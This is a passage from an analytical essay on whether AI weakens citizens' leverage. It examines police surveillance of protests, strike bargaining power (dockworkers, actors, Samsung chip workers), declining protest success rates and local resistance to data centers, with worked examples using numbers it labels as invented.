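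That protection depends on who controls the recordings, because police can lose their own footage or refuse to release it. Film of a massacre also matters less to a ruler who no longer needs foreign aid or loyal soldiers, since much of the damage from the Dili footage came from other people's reactions.

Courts and elected councils have stopped some police programs. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. In late 2022 the city's supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. A US appeals court ruled in 2021 that Baltimore's aerial surveillance, which could track people across the city, violated the Constitution. A British court found in 2020 that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

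Many of these limits were temporary or partial. South Wales Police changed its policy and resumed using the technology, and San Francisco's voters loosened the rules on police drones and cameras in 2024. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but still allowed tear gas. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. In China, security forces don't need permission to identify people by their faces, even under newer privacy rules, according to Laursen's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. So legal limits are strongest where governments are already least likely to use machines against a peaceful crowd, though they would make it harder for an elected leader to start doing so.

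### Signs that would count

More countries will probably use tear gas drones whether or not citizens lose leverage, because the drones are cheap and keep officers out of range of stones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that ten countries have used them by 2030 is 95% under the automated-force narrative and 85% under continuity. Reaching ten countries would then favor automated force by only 1.1 to 1. If robots cleared the streets and so let a ruler survive the mutiny imagined earlier, that would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of that were 10% under automated force and 0.5% under continuity, seeing it happen would favor automated force by 20 to 1.

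| Reading by 2030 | Favors automated force | Favors continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to use force on crowds | Software may release gas or fire without an officer's approval each time | An officer must approve every use |
| Police numbers | Fall for years while the government still breaks up large protests | Stay level, or fall only with budgets and crime |
| Officers present at large protests | A few operators replace most of the riot police | Drones fly above the usual number of officers |
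| Refusal by security forces | The ruler stays in power without them | The ruler falls or makes concessions |
| Access to police recordings | Only the executive can see or delete them | Courts, ombudsmen and journalists can obtain them |

Police numbers need the most careful reading because a police force, like an army, might shrink when it can't recruit. Protests might also fail for reasons unrelated to policing technology. Their success rate had already fallen from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010, according to figures cited in *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026). A fall in police numbers would be much stronger evidence if the police were turning away good applicants while the government quickly broke up large protests.

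## Do strikes and protests still win concessions?

Strikes still win large concessions from employers who can't replace the strikers, and the AI boom has made some workers harder to replace. In May 2026, chip workers at Samsung Electronics won bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each by threatening to strike. Campaigns to bring down governments fail more often than they did in the 1990s, but their success rate began falling well before current AI. There is little evidence so far that AI has made strikes or protests less effective.

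### What gives a strike its force?

How hard a strike hits an employer depends on how much of the loss the employer can recover through substitutes, such as managers, temporary staff, stockpiles or software:

*force of a strike = cost of the stoppage − cost recovered through substitutes*

At a hypothetical mortgage lender, all 500 loan processors go on strike. If nobody processed applications, the lender would lose $1 million a day, net of the wages it saves. Managers and temporary staff can recover $200,000 of that, so the strike costs $800,000 a day. If the processors have enough savings to hold out for 30 days, they can threaten the lender with a $24 million loss, and it should prefer to grant a raise that costs $15 million.

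Now suppose the lender installs an AI system that can check documents and draft decisions, recovering another $600,000 a day during a strike. The same 30-day strike now costs the lender only $6 million, so it can refuse the raise. The processors have lost three quarters of their leverage, although nobody has lost a job and the employment statistics look normal.

The share of the work that AI can do may not predict how much of a strike's losses it can prevent. If the law required a licensed employee to sign every loan, the lender would still lose $1 million a day in a strike even if AI could do 95% of the work. If only 25 employees had licenses, each would account for $40,000 of that daily loss, compared with $2,000 for each of the original 500. Those 25 employees would have a lot of leverage until the lender found other license holders or persuaded the legislature to change the law.

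### How often do Americans strike, and do they win?

In the United States, 30 major work stoppages began in 2025, compared with an average of 17.8 a year since 2006, and 306,800 workers took part, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026). The bureau counts stoppages that involve at least 1,000 workers and last at least one weekday shift, and it doesn't separate strikes from lockouts, in which the employer keeps workers out. About 1.8 million workers took part in major stoppages in 1974, but only 12,500 did in 2009, according to *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stronger unions. The number can also jump from 27,000 in one year to several hundred thousand a few years later, so a single year's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

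By contrast, Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker, which includes small strikes, recorded 303 stoppages in 2025. That was nearly 16% fewer than the year before, but stoppages in health care and social assistance rose 58.3%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (2026).

Who strikes matters more for citizen leverage than how many people strike. About 91% of the workers in the major stoppages of 2025 were in education, health care or public administration. AI can't yet nurse a patient or collect garbage, so we can learn little from many of these strikes about what happens when an employer has a good AI substitute. Programmers and customer-service staff, whose work is much more exposed to AI, are rarely unionized in the United States and rarely strike.

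The bureau doesn't record who won, so the best evidence comes from surveys and contracts. *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2024) used a long-running survey of American families and found that strikers' wages rose by 5–10% before the 1980s but on average didn't rise afterwards. *Desperate measures* (Rosenfeld) examined nearly every authorized stoppage between 1984 and 2002 and also found that strikes no longer raised pay. American strikes lost much of their power decades before ChatGPT, so if the average strike in 2030 wins nothing, that alone won't be a sign of AI's effect.

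Individual settlements often look better than these averages, partly because unions publicize their gains. The Economic Policy Institute mentions 3,200 striking Boeing machinists who won a 24% raise. Before the strike, Boeing had offered 20% over four years. The strike lasted more than three months and ended with 24% over five years, so the raise per year hardly changed. A fairer way to judge a strike is to compare the final contract with the employer's last offer before the walkout.

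### Dockworkers

By that measure, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts did very well. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them stopped work for three days. Before the strike, their employers had offered raises of nearly 50% over six years, and they increased the offer to 62% to end it. Fortune (2025) reports that this takes the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. The employers gave in quickly because they had nobody else to unload the ships.

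The two sides took until January 2025 to agree on automation. Their *Master Contract*, published by the employers' alliance USMX, runs until September 30, 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote operation of the large cranes that move containers between ship and shore. Nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved it, according to another Fortune (2025) article.

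The contract still allows more automation than the union wanted. The union had firmly rejected even semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive, a shipping magazine. Employers may now install remotely operated cranes in the storage yards, as long as there is one operator per crane whenever a terminal is serving trucks and ships at the same time. Before introducing most other new technology, an employer has to negotiate staffing with the local union. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a national committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final, so the union can delay many machines but can't always stop them. These steps can take about seven months, not counting the hearing.

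The contract also shows how workers can profit from a technology that replaces them. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid royalties on containers that union members neither pack nor unpack. Two of these royalties, at $1 per ton each, supplement dockworkers' wages. Containers eliminated most jobs loading cargo by hand, so the union protected its members' incomes better than their jobs. But dockworkers negotiated the royalties while the ports still needed them. Citizens hoping for a similar arrangement might lack that leverage if AI had already taken over much of the economy.

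### Performers

Striking actors face an unusual problem because AI can imitate them. American film and television actors struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over this issue. They won a contract that required studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay for it. The contract gave them less protection against synthetic performers that don't resemble any particular person. A studio that wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain.

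Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025. Their contract requires consent for replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't use the replicas to generate new material in place of the strikers. The clause may give performers less leverage in a few years, because a game company could use a synthetic voice that isn't based on any union member. Performers would then depend on audiences still preferring human actors.

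These strikes lasted much longer than the dockworkers' strike, but AI probably wasn't the reason. Employers could wait because studios had finished films to release and many games already in development were exempt from the strike.

### Chip workers

The AI boom has strengthened the position of workers who make memory chips. SK hynix set aside 10% of its annual operating profit for staff bonuses, and employees at its rival Samsung wanted the same, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Samsung's union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026.

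About 48,000 Samsung union members planned to strike for 18 days. In May, the government mediated a last-minute deal with the company, which accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports (The Jakarta Post, 2026). The deal sets aside 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for special bonuses, and 73.7% of voting members approved it (Quartz, 2026). ARY News' *Samsung workers approve massive bonus deal after big AI profits* (2026) puts the bonus at roughly $370,000 for each of about 78,000 employees.

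Those bonuses would cost Samsung about $29 billion for the year. The strike might have cost less. At the rate of profit Samsung announced for the third quarter of 2026, a complete 18-day shutdown would cost very roughly 20 trillion won, or $15 billion. But a chip factory is slow to restart, customers could have turned to competitors, and the union could have struck again. Even without the threat of a strike, Samsung needed to pay generous bonuses to stop its engineers leaving for SK hynix.

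Samsung's workers outside its chip business gained very little. Chip workers can receive up to 600 million won each, while employees in phones, televisions and appliances received stock worth about 6 million won, according to ITHome's *Samsung DX staff protest unfair bonus distribution* (2026). Thousands of them rallied in November. Their division was losing money, and they blamed the high price of memory chips for part of its costs. The boom that gave their colleagues so much leverage may therefore have weakened their own position. Samsung's largest union lost its majority status after membership fell sharply, according to Fan's *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (2026).

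Other workers have tried to follow the chip workers' example. Unions in the car and heavy industries have demanded larger bonuses, and some also want protection from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *SKHY Stock Slides Premarket* (2026) reports that workers at the American chipmaker Micron in Taiwan planned a strike in October over profit sharing.

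Samsung Biologics, which manufactures drugs for other companies, has been less willing to concede. In November, after more than six months of conflict, its union was still demanding a 9.5% raise and bonuses worth 15% of operating profit, while the company was offering a 6.2% raise and a one-time bonus. About 2,800 workers had struck for five days in May, and the union struck again in November. The November strike posed little risk to production because a court ruling requires the union to keep key manufacturing running, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike* (2026). The ruling weakened the strike by protecting the company from most of the loss, much as AI did for the invented mortgage lender.

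The chip workers' victory is evidence that AI can raise some people's leverage, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence about citizens in general, because the employees eligible for the new bonuses make up less than 0.2% of South Korea's population, and people who make AI hardware would probably be among the last workers to become unnecessary in an AI-based economy.

### Why haven't AI developers' staff gone on strike?

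The people who build frontier models should have a lot of leverage, since they are scarce and their employers are racing one another. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signers, Fortune (2026) reports. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

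Unlike the Samsung union's campaign, the letter was hardly a labor dispute. A chief executive was among the signers, and the letter asked Washington, rather than the signers' employers, to act. It didn't threaten a strike or mass resignations. It also asked for the ability to slow AI down if necessary, rather than for an immediate slowdown.

AI companies responded sympathetically. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Sam Altman said the day after the letter came out that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Axios also reported that no company felt able to slow down alone. A company can easily agree with the letter if it can wait for its competitors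 to slow down first. Even a pause in training wouldn't clearly show that staff pressure had worked, because a company might pause after a security failure instead.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he did. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that they also had a financial reason to want him back, because a more commercial OpenAI could make their equity worth millions of dollars. A strike for slower development would put some of that money at risk. AI developers' staff haven't tried such a strike, so nobody knows how much it could achieve.

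### Why do fewer campaigns against governments succeed?

Most of the long-run evidence on protest comes from the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset, which covers campaigns to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory. It leaves out protests with smaller aims, such as stopping a tax, so it provides little evidence about everyday concessions.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) combined NAVCO with another dataset and counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among those that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. As mentioned earlier, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's data fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% in the 2010s.

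Researchers disagree about exactly when the decline began. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which uses NAVCO data from 1945 to 2013, dates it to 2001. The Harvard Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements for democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010, but it counts a different set of movements, so its figure doesn't show that the success rate has fallen from 34% to 10%.

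One explanation is that governments have learned how to respond. Waging Nonviolence (2017) summarizes Chenoweth's account of how rulers keep elites loyal and send infiltrators to divide movements. Peace Science Digest also reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings have become less common.

Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. In the 1990s the average campaign attracted 2.7% of the population at its peak, but since 2010 the figure has been only 1.3%. More than half of nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third earlier. Social media helps organizers gather a crowd quickly, but it doesn't give them an organization that can negotiate, and it makes them easier to monitor.

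Chenoweth also argues that recent movements have relied too much on marches, because a general strike can damage the economy more and so win concessions sooner. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. In February 2020, Hong Kong's hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China because of Covid, and the government closed all but three of the checkpoints. If AI made strikes easier to defeat, it would also weaken one of protesters' best tactics.

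None of these explanations depends on language models, and Chenoweth's figures end in 2019. A success rate of only a third for campaigns between now and 2030 would fit the continuity baseline at least as well as any of the four narratives.

### Nepal and Georgia

Young people in Nepal brought down their government in two days. In early September 2025, the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Protesters already angry about corruption filled the streets on September 8, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament. More than 70 people died in the unrest. Protesters debated candidates for interim prime minister on the chat platform Discord, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, soon took the post.

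Georgia's protesters got much less, even though they held out for much longer. They began gathering nightly in November 2024, after the government put off talks on joining the European Union until 2028. They wanted a new election, but a year later they had neither an election nor a resumption of talks. They organized a nationwide strike in January 2025, but it lasted only three hours.

Nepal's movement won despite having several of the weaknesses Chenoweth describes. It organized online, had no clear leader and included people who turned violent. Nepal and Georgia are only two cases, too few to overturn a pattern based on hundreds. Their governments also differed in how much support they kept. Oli's ministers were already resigning when he lost power, and the army didn't rescue him, while Georgia's ruling party and police stayed loyal.

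AI may have slightly helped Georgia's government withstand protests. The authorities used facial recognition to identify and fine people who blocked roads, and raised the fine to 5,000 lari (about $1,800), more than twice the average monthly wage. This let them easily punish people night after night. But the fines don't explain why the government survived the first weeks, when the crowds were largest.

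### The strikes and protests that never happen

Strikes and protests are not a random sample of conflicts. A strike costs both sides money, so an employer and a union that agreed on who would win could settle on similar terms without one. Strikes often happen because the two sides disagree about how strong each side is. Samsung's chip workers won one of the biggest settlements of 2026 without carrying out their planned 18-day strike, so a study of strike outcomes could easily miss that settlement.

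The success rate of strikes can rise while workers lose leverage, because weaker unions may stop striking. Suppose 100 unions strike each year. Forty represent workers who are hard to replace, and 30 of those unions win. The other 60 represent workers who are easier to replace, and 12 of those win, so the overall success rate is 42%. If AI then makes the second group of workers so easy to replace that they stop striking, only the first 40 unions still strike. The success rate rises to 75%, but the number of victories falls from 42 to 30.

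The average results in Massenkoff and Wilmers' study have a similar problem. Some unions strike to prevent a pay cut, so a strike that leaves wages unchanged can still have been worthwhile if members would have earned less without it.

The success rate of protests can also fall without governments becoming stronger. If social media makes it easier to start a campaign, weak movements that would not have started one before will try and fail. Chenoweth counted 60 new nonviolent campaigns in the 2000s and at least 96 in the 2010s. If 40% of the first group and 33% of the second succeeded, the number of successes would have risen from 24 to about 32. This comparison is rough because some of the later campaigns had not ended by 2019.

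Protest may look more powerful than it is if people mostly protest when they can see that a government is weak. Chenoweth rejects this explanation because nonviolent campaigns still do better than violent ones after accounting for regime type, repression and military strength. This is a good reply, but researchers can only account for what they can measure, and organizers may hear that the generals are unhappy long before any dataset shows it.

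A credible threat may also win concessions before any campaign begins. If a government drops a fuel tax because unions are planning a general strike, that concession would not appear in NAVCO. To measure leverage properly, researchers would need to follow conflicts from the start, including those that end without a strike or protest. For labor, they could take every large union contract due to expire in a given year and compare the employer's first offer with the final terms, whether or not workers went on strike.

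### Which patterns would favor each narrative?

The most useful comparison is between people AI can replace and people it can't.

| Pattern by 2030 | Narrative it favors | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in automatable jobs win much less than before, while nurses and dockworkers still win | Gradual displacement or rentier state | A slump in office industries |
| Governments rich in AI revenue ignore general strikes that once won concessions | Rentier state | Divided unions or low turnout |
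| Protests fail against machines that need few operators, while strikes against employers still succeed | Automated force | Loyal police or smaller crowds |
| Staff at frontier AI developers can no longer win by threatening to leave, while other skilled workers can | Exclusive access | A surplus of AI researchers |
| People in automatable jobs win about as much as before, with or without a strike | Continuity | Employers have been slow to adopt AI |

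Suppose researchers followed large contract negotiations through 2030 and found that workers in automatable jobs had fallen far behind other workers. If the chance of that were 40% under gradual displacement and 10% under continuity (both numbers are invented), the finding would favor gradual displacement by 4 to 1. Finding no such gap would favor continuity by only 1.5 to 1, because even under gradual displacement, employers might need longer to turn AI into a usable substitute.

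Health care strikes increased in 2025 while strikes overall declined, which slightly resembles the first pattern in the table. But these figures count strikes rather than concessions, and nurses may simply have had more grievances.

The dockworkers' contract will provide a clearer test when it expires on September 30, 2030. It largely rules out strikes until then, so a lack of strikes before that date will mean little. By the time it expires, employers will know much more about what automated terminals can do. If they could keep most cargo moving through a strike and so force the union to accept full automation, that would be strong evidence that AI had begun to take away workers' leverage in physical work. Drago and Laine expect this to happen later than in offices.

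## What does local opposition to data centers show about citizens' leverage?

Americans have stopped or delayed more than a hundred data centers since the start of 2026, and nearly every town that voted on limiting new ones in November approved the limits. Yet developers began building twice as much capacity in the year to October as in the year before. Residents have power over where data centers go and what they cost, but so far they have had little effect on how many get built.

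### What can a town refuse?

A data center needs a physical site, so the people who live nearby have leverage through their town's permission to build. AI could weaken a strike by doing the strikers' work, but it can't replace that permission. This leverage doesn't depend on residents' jobs, so retired people, for example, can still use it by speaking at a zoning hearing.

| What a data center needs | Who can usually refuse it | How a developer might get around a refusal |
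|---|---|---|
| Land with the right zoning | County board, city council or sometimes voters | Choose another town, or sue |
| Water for cooling | City utility or water district | Install cooling that reuses water |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator or state utility commission | Generate power on site |
| Air permit for generators | State environmental agency | Rely on the grid |
| Tax breaks | State legislature, county or city | Pay the full tax, or build in another state |

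A town's bargaining power depends on the developer's alternatives:

*largest concession = project's value here − its value at the best alternative site*

A statewide pause gives citizens much more leverage than one town's ban because it leaves the developer with worse alternatives. Suppose a project would earn its developer $1 billion in one town and $950 million in the next. The first town can ask for up to $50 million before the developer leaves. If the whole state refuses and the best site outside it would earn only $600 million, the state can ask for up to $400 million.

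### How many projects have residents stopped?

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes and adds up the value of projects that opposition has blocked or delayed. The table includes its figures and a count from Relae that covers only cancellations.

| Period | Tracker | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | – | $64 billion |
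| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | – | $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae (cancellations only) | 16 | $64 billion |

The full-year 2025 figure comes from PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figure comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

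Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, classed only $18 billion of that total as blocked. The other $46 billion was for delayed projects, which may still be built in full.

Data Center Watch also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, and describes its research as "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". It charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025, and it sells the project-level data that an outsider would need to check its totals. Companies are more likely to pay for its reports if they think opposition is a serious risk. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) calls the quarter's $130 billion roughly equal to the total for 2025, although it was about a sixth lower. The report also calls the surge structural rather than cyclical, but Data Center Watch's own count fell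 by almost half in the next quarter.

Relae's stricter count found 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, possibly for more than one reason. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, also attributes the industry's troubles to higher interest rates and nervous lenders. Earlier in the year, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described shortages of power and grid equipment.

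### Is the country building fewer data centers?

Developers had 58 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity under construction in November 2026, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026). Cleanview, which sells its data, uses satellite images to record when developers lay foundations and put up steel. This is a better measure than announcements, because companies announce far more than they build.

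Construction starts fell from a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter to 8.4 GW in the third, still 55% more than a year earlier. October was the second-biggest month on record. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's total, so a few huge sites can move these figures a lot.

Cleanview estimates that the data centers started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, or very roughly $300 billion a quarter. Relae's $64 billion of cancellations is about a fifth of that quarterly figure. But many of the canceled projects might never have gone ahead. Hindustan Times reports that analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned US pipeline credible. If the same was true of the canceled projects, residents stopped about $22 billion of construction that would otherwise have happened, or 7% of a typical quarter. The share could be higher, because some developers'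 announced costs may leave out the chips.

A company that loses one site may build at another. So far, there is little sign that companies are moving abroad. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that companies leased a record 18 GW of data center capacity worldwide in the third quarter. North America accounted for 13.5 GW of that, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). But within Europe, demand has moved north. The Nordic countries now account for 49% of European leasing, compared with 23% for Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin combined. Amsterdam and Dublin have both restricted new data centers because of pressure on their grids, though cheap power and cold air also attract companies to the Nordic countries.

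### A win in Virginia and a defeat in Texas

Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 233 data center buildings, which provided roughly 39% of the county's budget in fiscal 2026. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Ashburn, and in July 2026 it filed plans for four more data center buildings. Residents objected, and a county supervisor promised to fight the project. Amazon and the county disagreed about what the zoning allowed.

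Amazon gave up in October, promising never to build data centers on the land and to use most of it for homes and businesses instead. It will also give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing, together worth about $70 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post and Fortune.

Loudoun depends on data centers far more than South Korea depends on its chipmakers, yet its officials sided with residents, which counts somewhat against the rentier-state narrative. But refusing one more project cost the county little because it could keep taxing the other 233 buildings. A county waiting for its first data center, with no other way to pay for its schools, would face a harder choice.

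Residents of Hill County, Texas, had less success. Dozens urged county leaders to act, and in 2026 the county banned data center construction in its rural areas for a year. State senator Paul Bettencourt said rural areas should wait for the legislature, according to *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*. A developer then sued, and the county rescinded the ban, as TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports. Residents had persuaded their local officials, but Texas counties have very little power over land use, and it was unclear whether those officials had the authority to refuse data centers.

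### What did Texas actually pause?

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any went further. He called Texans' safety and quality of life his priority in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). His letter also mentioned affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for communities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times Texas's record peak demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers.

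The queue was much less solid than it looked. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put only 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The state also knew little about the projects. When the utility commission earlier asked 377 data center firms about their water and power use, only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. After Abbott threatened to deny them a connection, the response rate reached 95%. The state gained information, but the public may not see much of it. By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to publishing their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

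The pause also had large gaps. It did not apply to sites that generate their own power or to places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle." KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays, far fewer than the 1,800 projects in most headlines.

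In September, Abbott closed one of these gaps by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until the audit was complete. The agency resumed its normal reviews on November 16, after ERCOT had finished collecting information but before it had reported any findings. The grid pause still appeared to be in force at the end of November.

The first permit after the restart apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that activists in the surrounding county had protested that the project would use up water and raise electricity bills. They had little hope of stopping it through local zoning, because Starbase became a city in 2025 after a vote in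 which most of the voters worked for SpaceX or had ties to it. Local consent protects only people who live in the jurisdiction that gives it, and a company with enough employees in an area can form a new jurisdiction there.

### Data centers on the ballot

By the day after the November 2026 election, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers that year and chosen tighter limits in 46 of them, according to Ballotpedia's count in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it.

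These towns are not a random sample, because more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, and people rarely collect signatures for a vote they expect to lose. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In a Pew survey described in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data center in their area.

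Data centers were also an issue in statewide races. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium, beat Abbott in Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers." Keith Durkin, an Ohio political researcher, cautioned against tying the results too closely to data centers. He is probably right, since voters were also angry about prices and the war with Iran.

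In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills. The commission does little else, so it is easier to tell what these voters were objecting to.

### How has the industry responded?

Some developers now offer money. The day after the Ashburn deal, President Trump urged them to pay communities or individuals a "dividend" and get their projects built. Texas has tried to make payment compulsory. In June 2026, Governor Abbott told the utility commission to make data centers pay the full cost of their electric infrastructure, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). Either approach can leave residents better off without stopping any data centers from being built.

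Other developers avoid the grid. Kern describes a Chevron power plant that will supply a Microsoft data center without a grid connection. Avoiding the grid removes the grid operator's veto but makes the developer depend on an air permit and a gas supply. It can also be worse for the neighbors, who get a power plant as well as a data center.

A higher level of government can override a local refusal. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and to offer federal land for them, where town councils have much less say. Congress would probably have to pass a law to remove local zoning powers over private land, which looks harder now that Democrats are about to control both chambers. States can also overrule towns that want data centers. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers in July 2026, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders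 pause on new data center approvals pending audit*.

The industry and its allies have spent heavily on elections. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that they outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 on the November measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group opposes the industry and has reason to exaggerate the ratio, but the industry's failure would be striking even if its advantage were much smaller. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, though he supported Republicans and conservative groups in general as well as pro-AI candidates.

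Political spending may achieve more on issues that are less visible to voters than a nearby data center. Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from AI investors and executives, has focused on candidates' positions on AI regulation. But AI companies disagree about regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor it.

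### Real power, or only a higher price?

This record could mean that citizens still have real power over AI. Amazon abandoned a site that had cost it $427 million. Texas's governor, who had promoted the state as the center of AI development, paused new grid connections three months before an election. According to Cleanview, nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of the country's planned data center capacity. If all nine follow through, developers will have far fewer alternatives, and by the earlier formula citizens could demand much more from them.

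On a more pessimistic reading, residents can only raise the price of AI until companies finish building or move elsewhere. A town has the most power before construction starts. Once a data center is running, new zoning rules usually don't apply to it, and replacing old chips with better ones rarely needs a council's approval. Governments can still influence it through property taxes, water rates and electricity rules. For example, a 2025 Texas law requires new large electricity users to accept being cut off in a grid emergency. But a government that relies on the tax revenue may be reluctant to use these powers.

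The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better so far, mainly because construction has kept growing. Residents also object mostly to local harms: higher bills, noise, and the loss of water and green space. A developer can address all of these without giving residents any say in what the AI does or who can use it. Still, the statewide pauses are too recent to have had much effect on construction, so this judgment could change quickly.

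| Reading by 2030 | Favors lasting power over AI | Favors power over price and place only |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in states with pauses | Falls, and other places don't make up the loss | Resumes within a year or two, or moves |
| Self-powered sites | States apply the same limits to them | They become the usual way around a pause |
| Local vetoes | Survive lawsuits and new laws | Courts, states or Congress remove them |
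| Data centers already running | Governments win new taxes or limits on their use | Owners concede little after construction |
| What residents win | A lasting share of income, or a say in how companies use AI | One-time payments and quieter equipment |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that construction starts in the nine states will halve by the end of 2028, without other places making up the loss, with a probability of 30% if citizens' power is lasting and 5% if the pessimistic reading is right. That outcome would favor lasting power by 6 to 1. If it didn't happen, the evidence would favor the pessimistic reading by only about 1.4 to 1, because citizens with lasting power might use it to win better terms rather than to stop construction.

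A financial crash could also halve construction, but if lenders caused the decline, starts should fall about as much in the other 41 states as in the states with pauses. A decline caused by voters should begin in the states with pauses, soon after the new governors take office in early 2027.

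## Is access to the strongest AI models narrowing?

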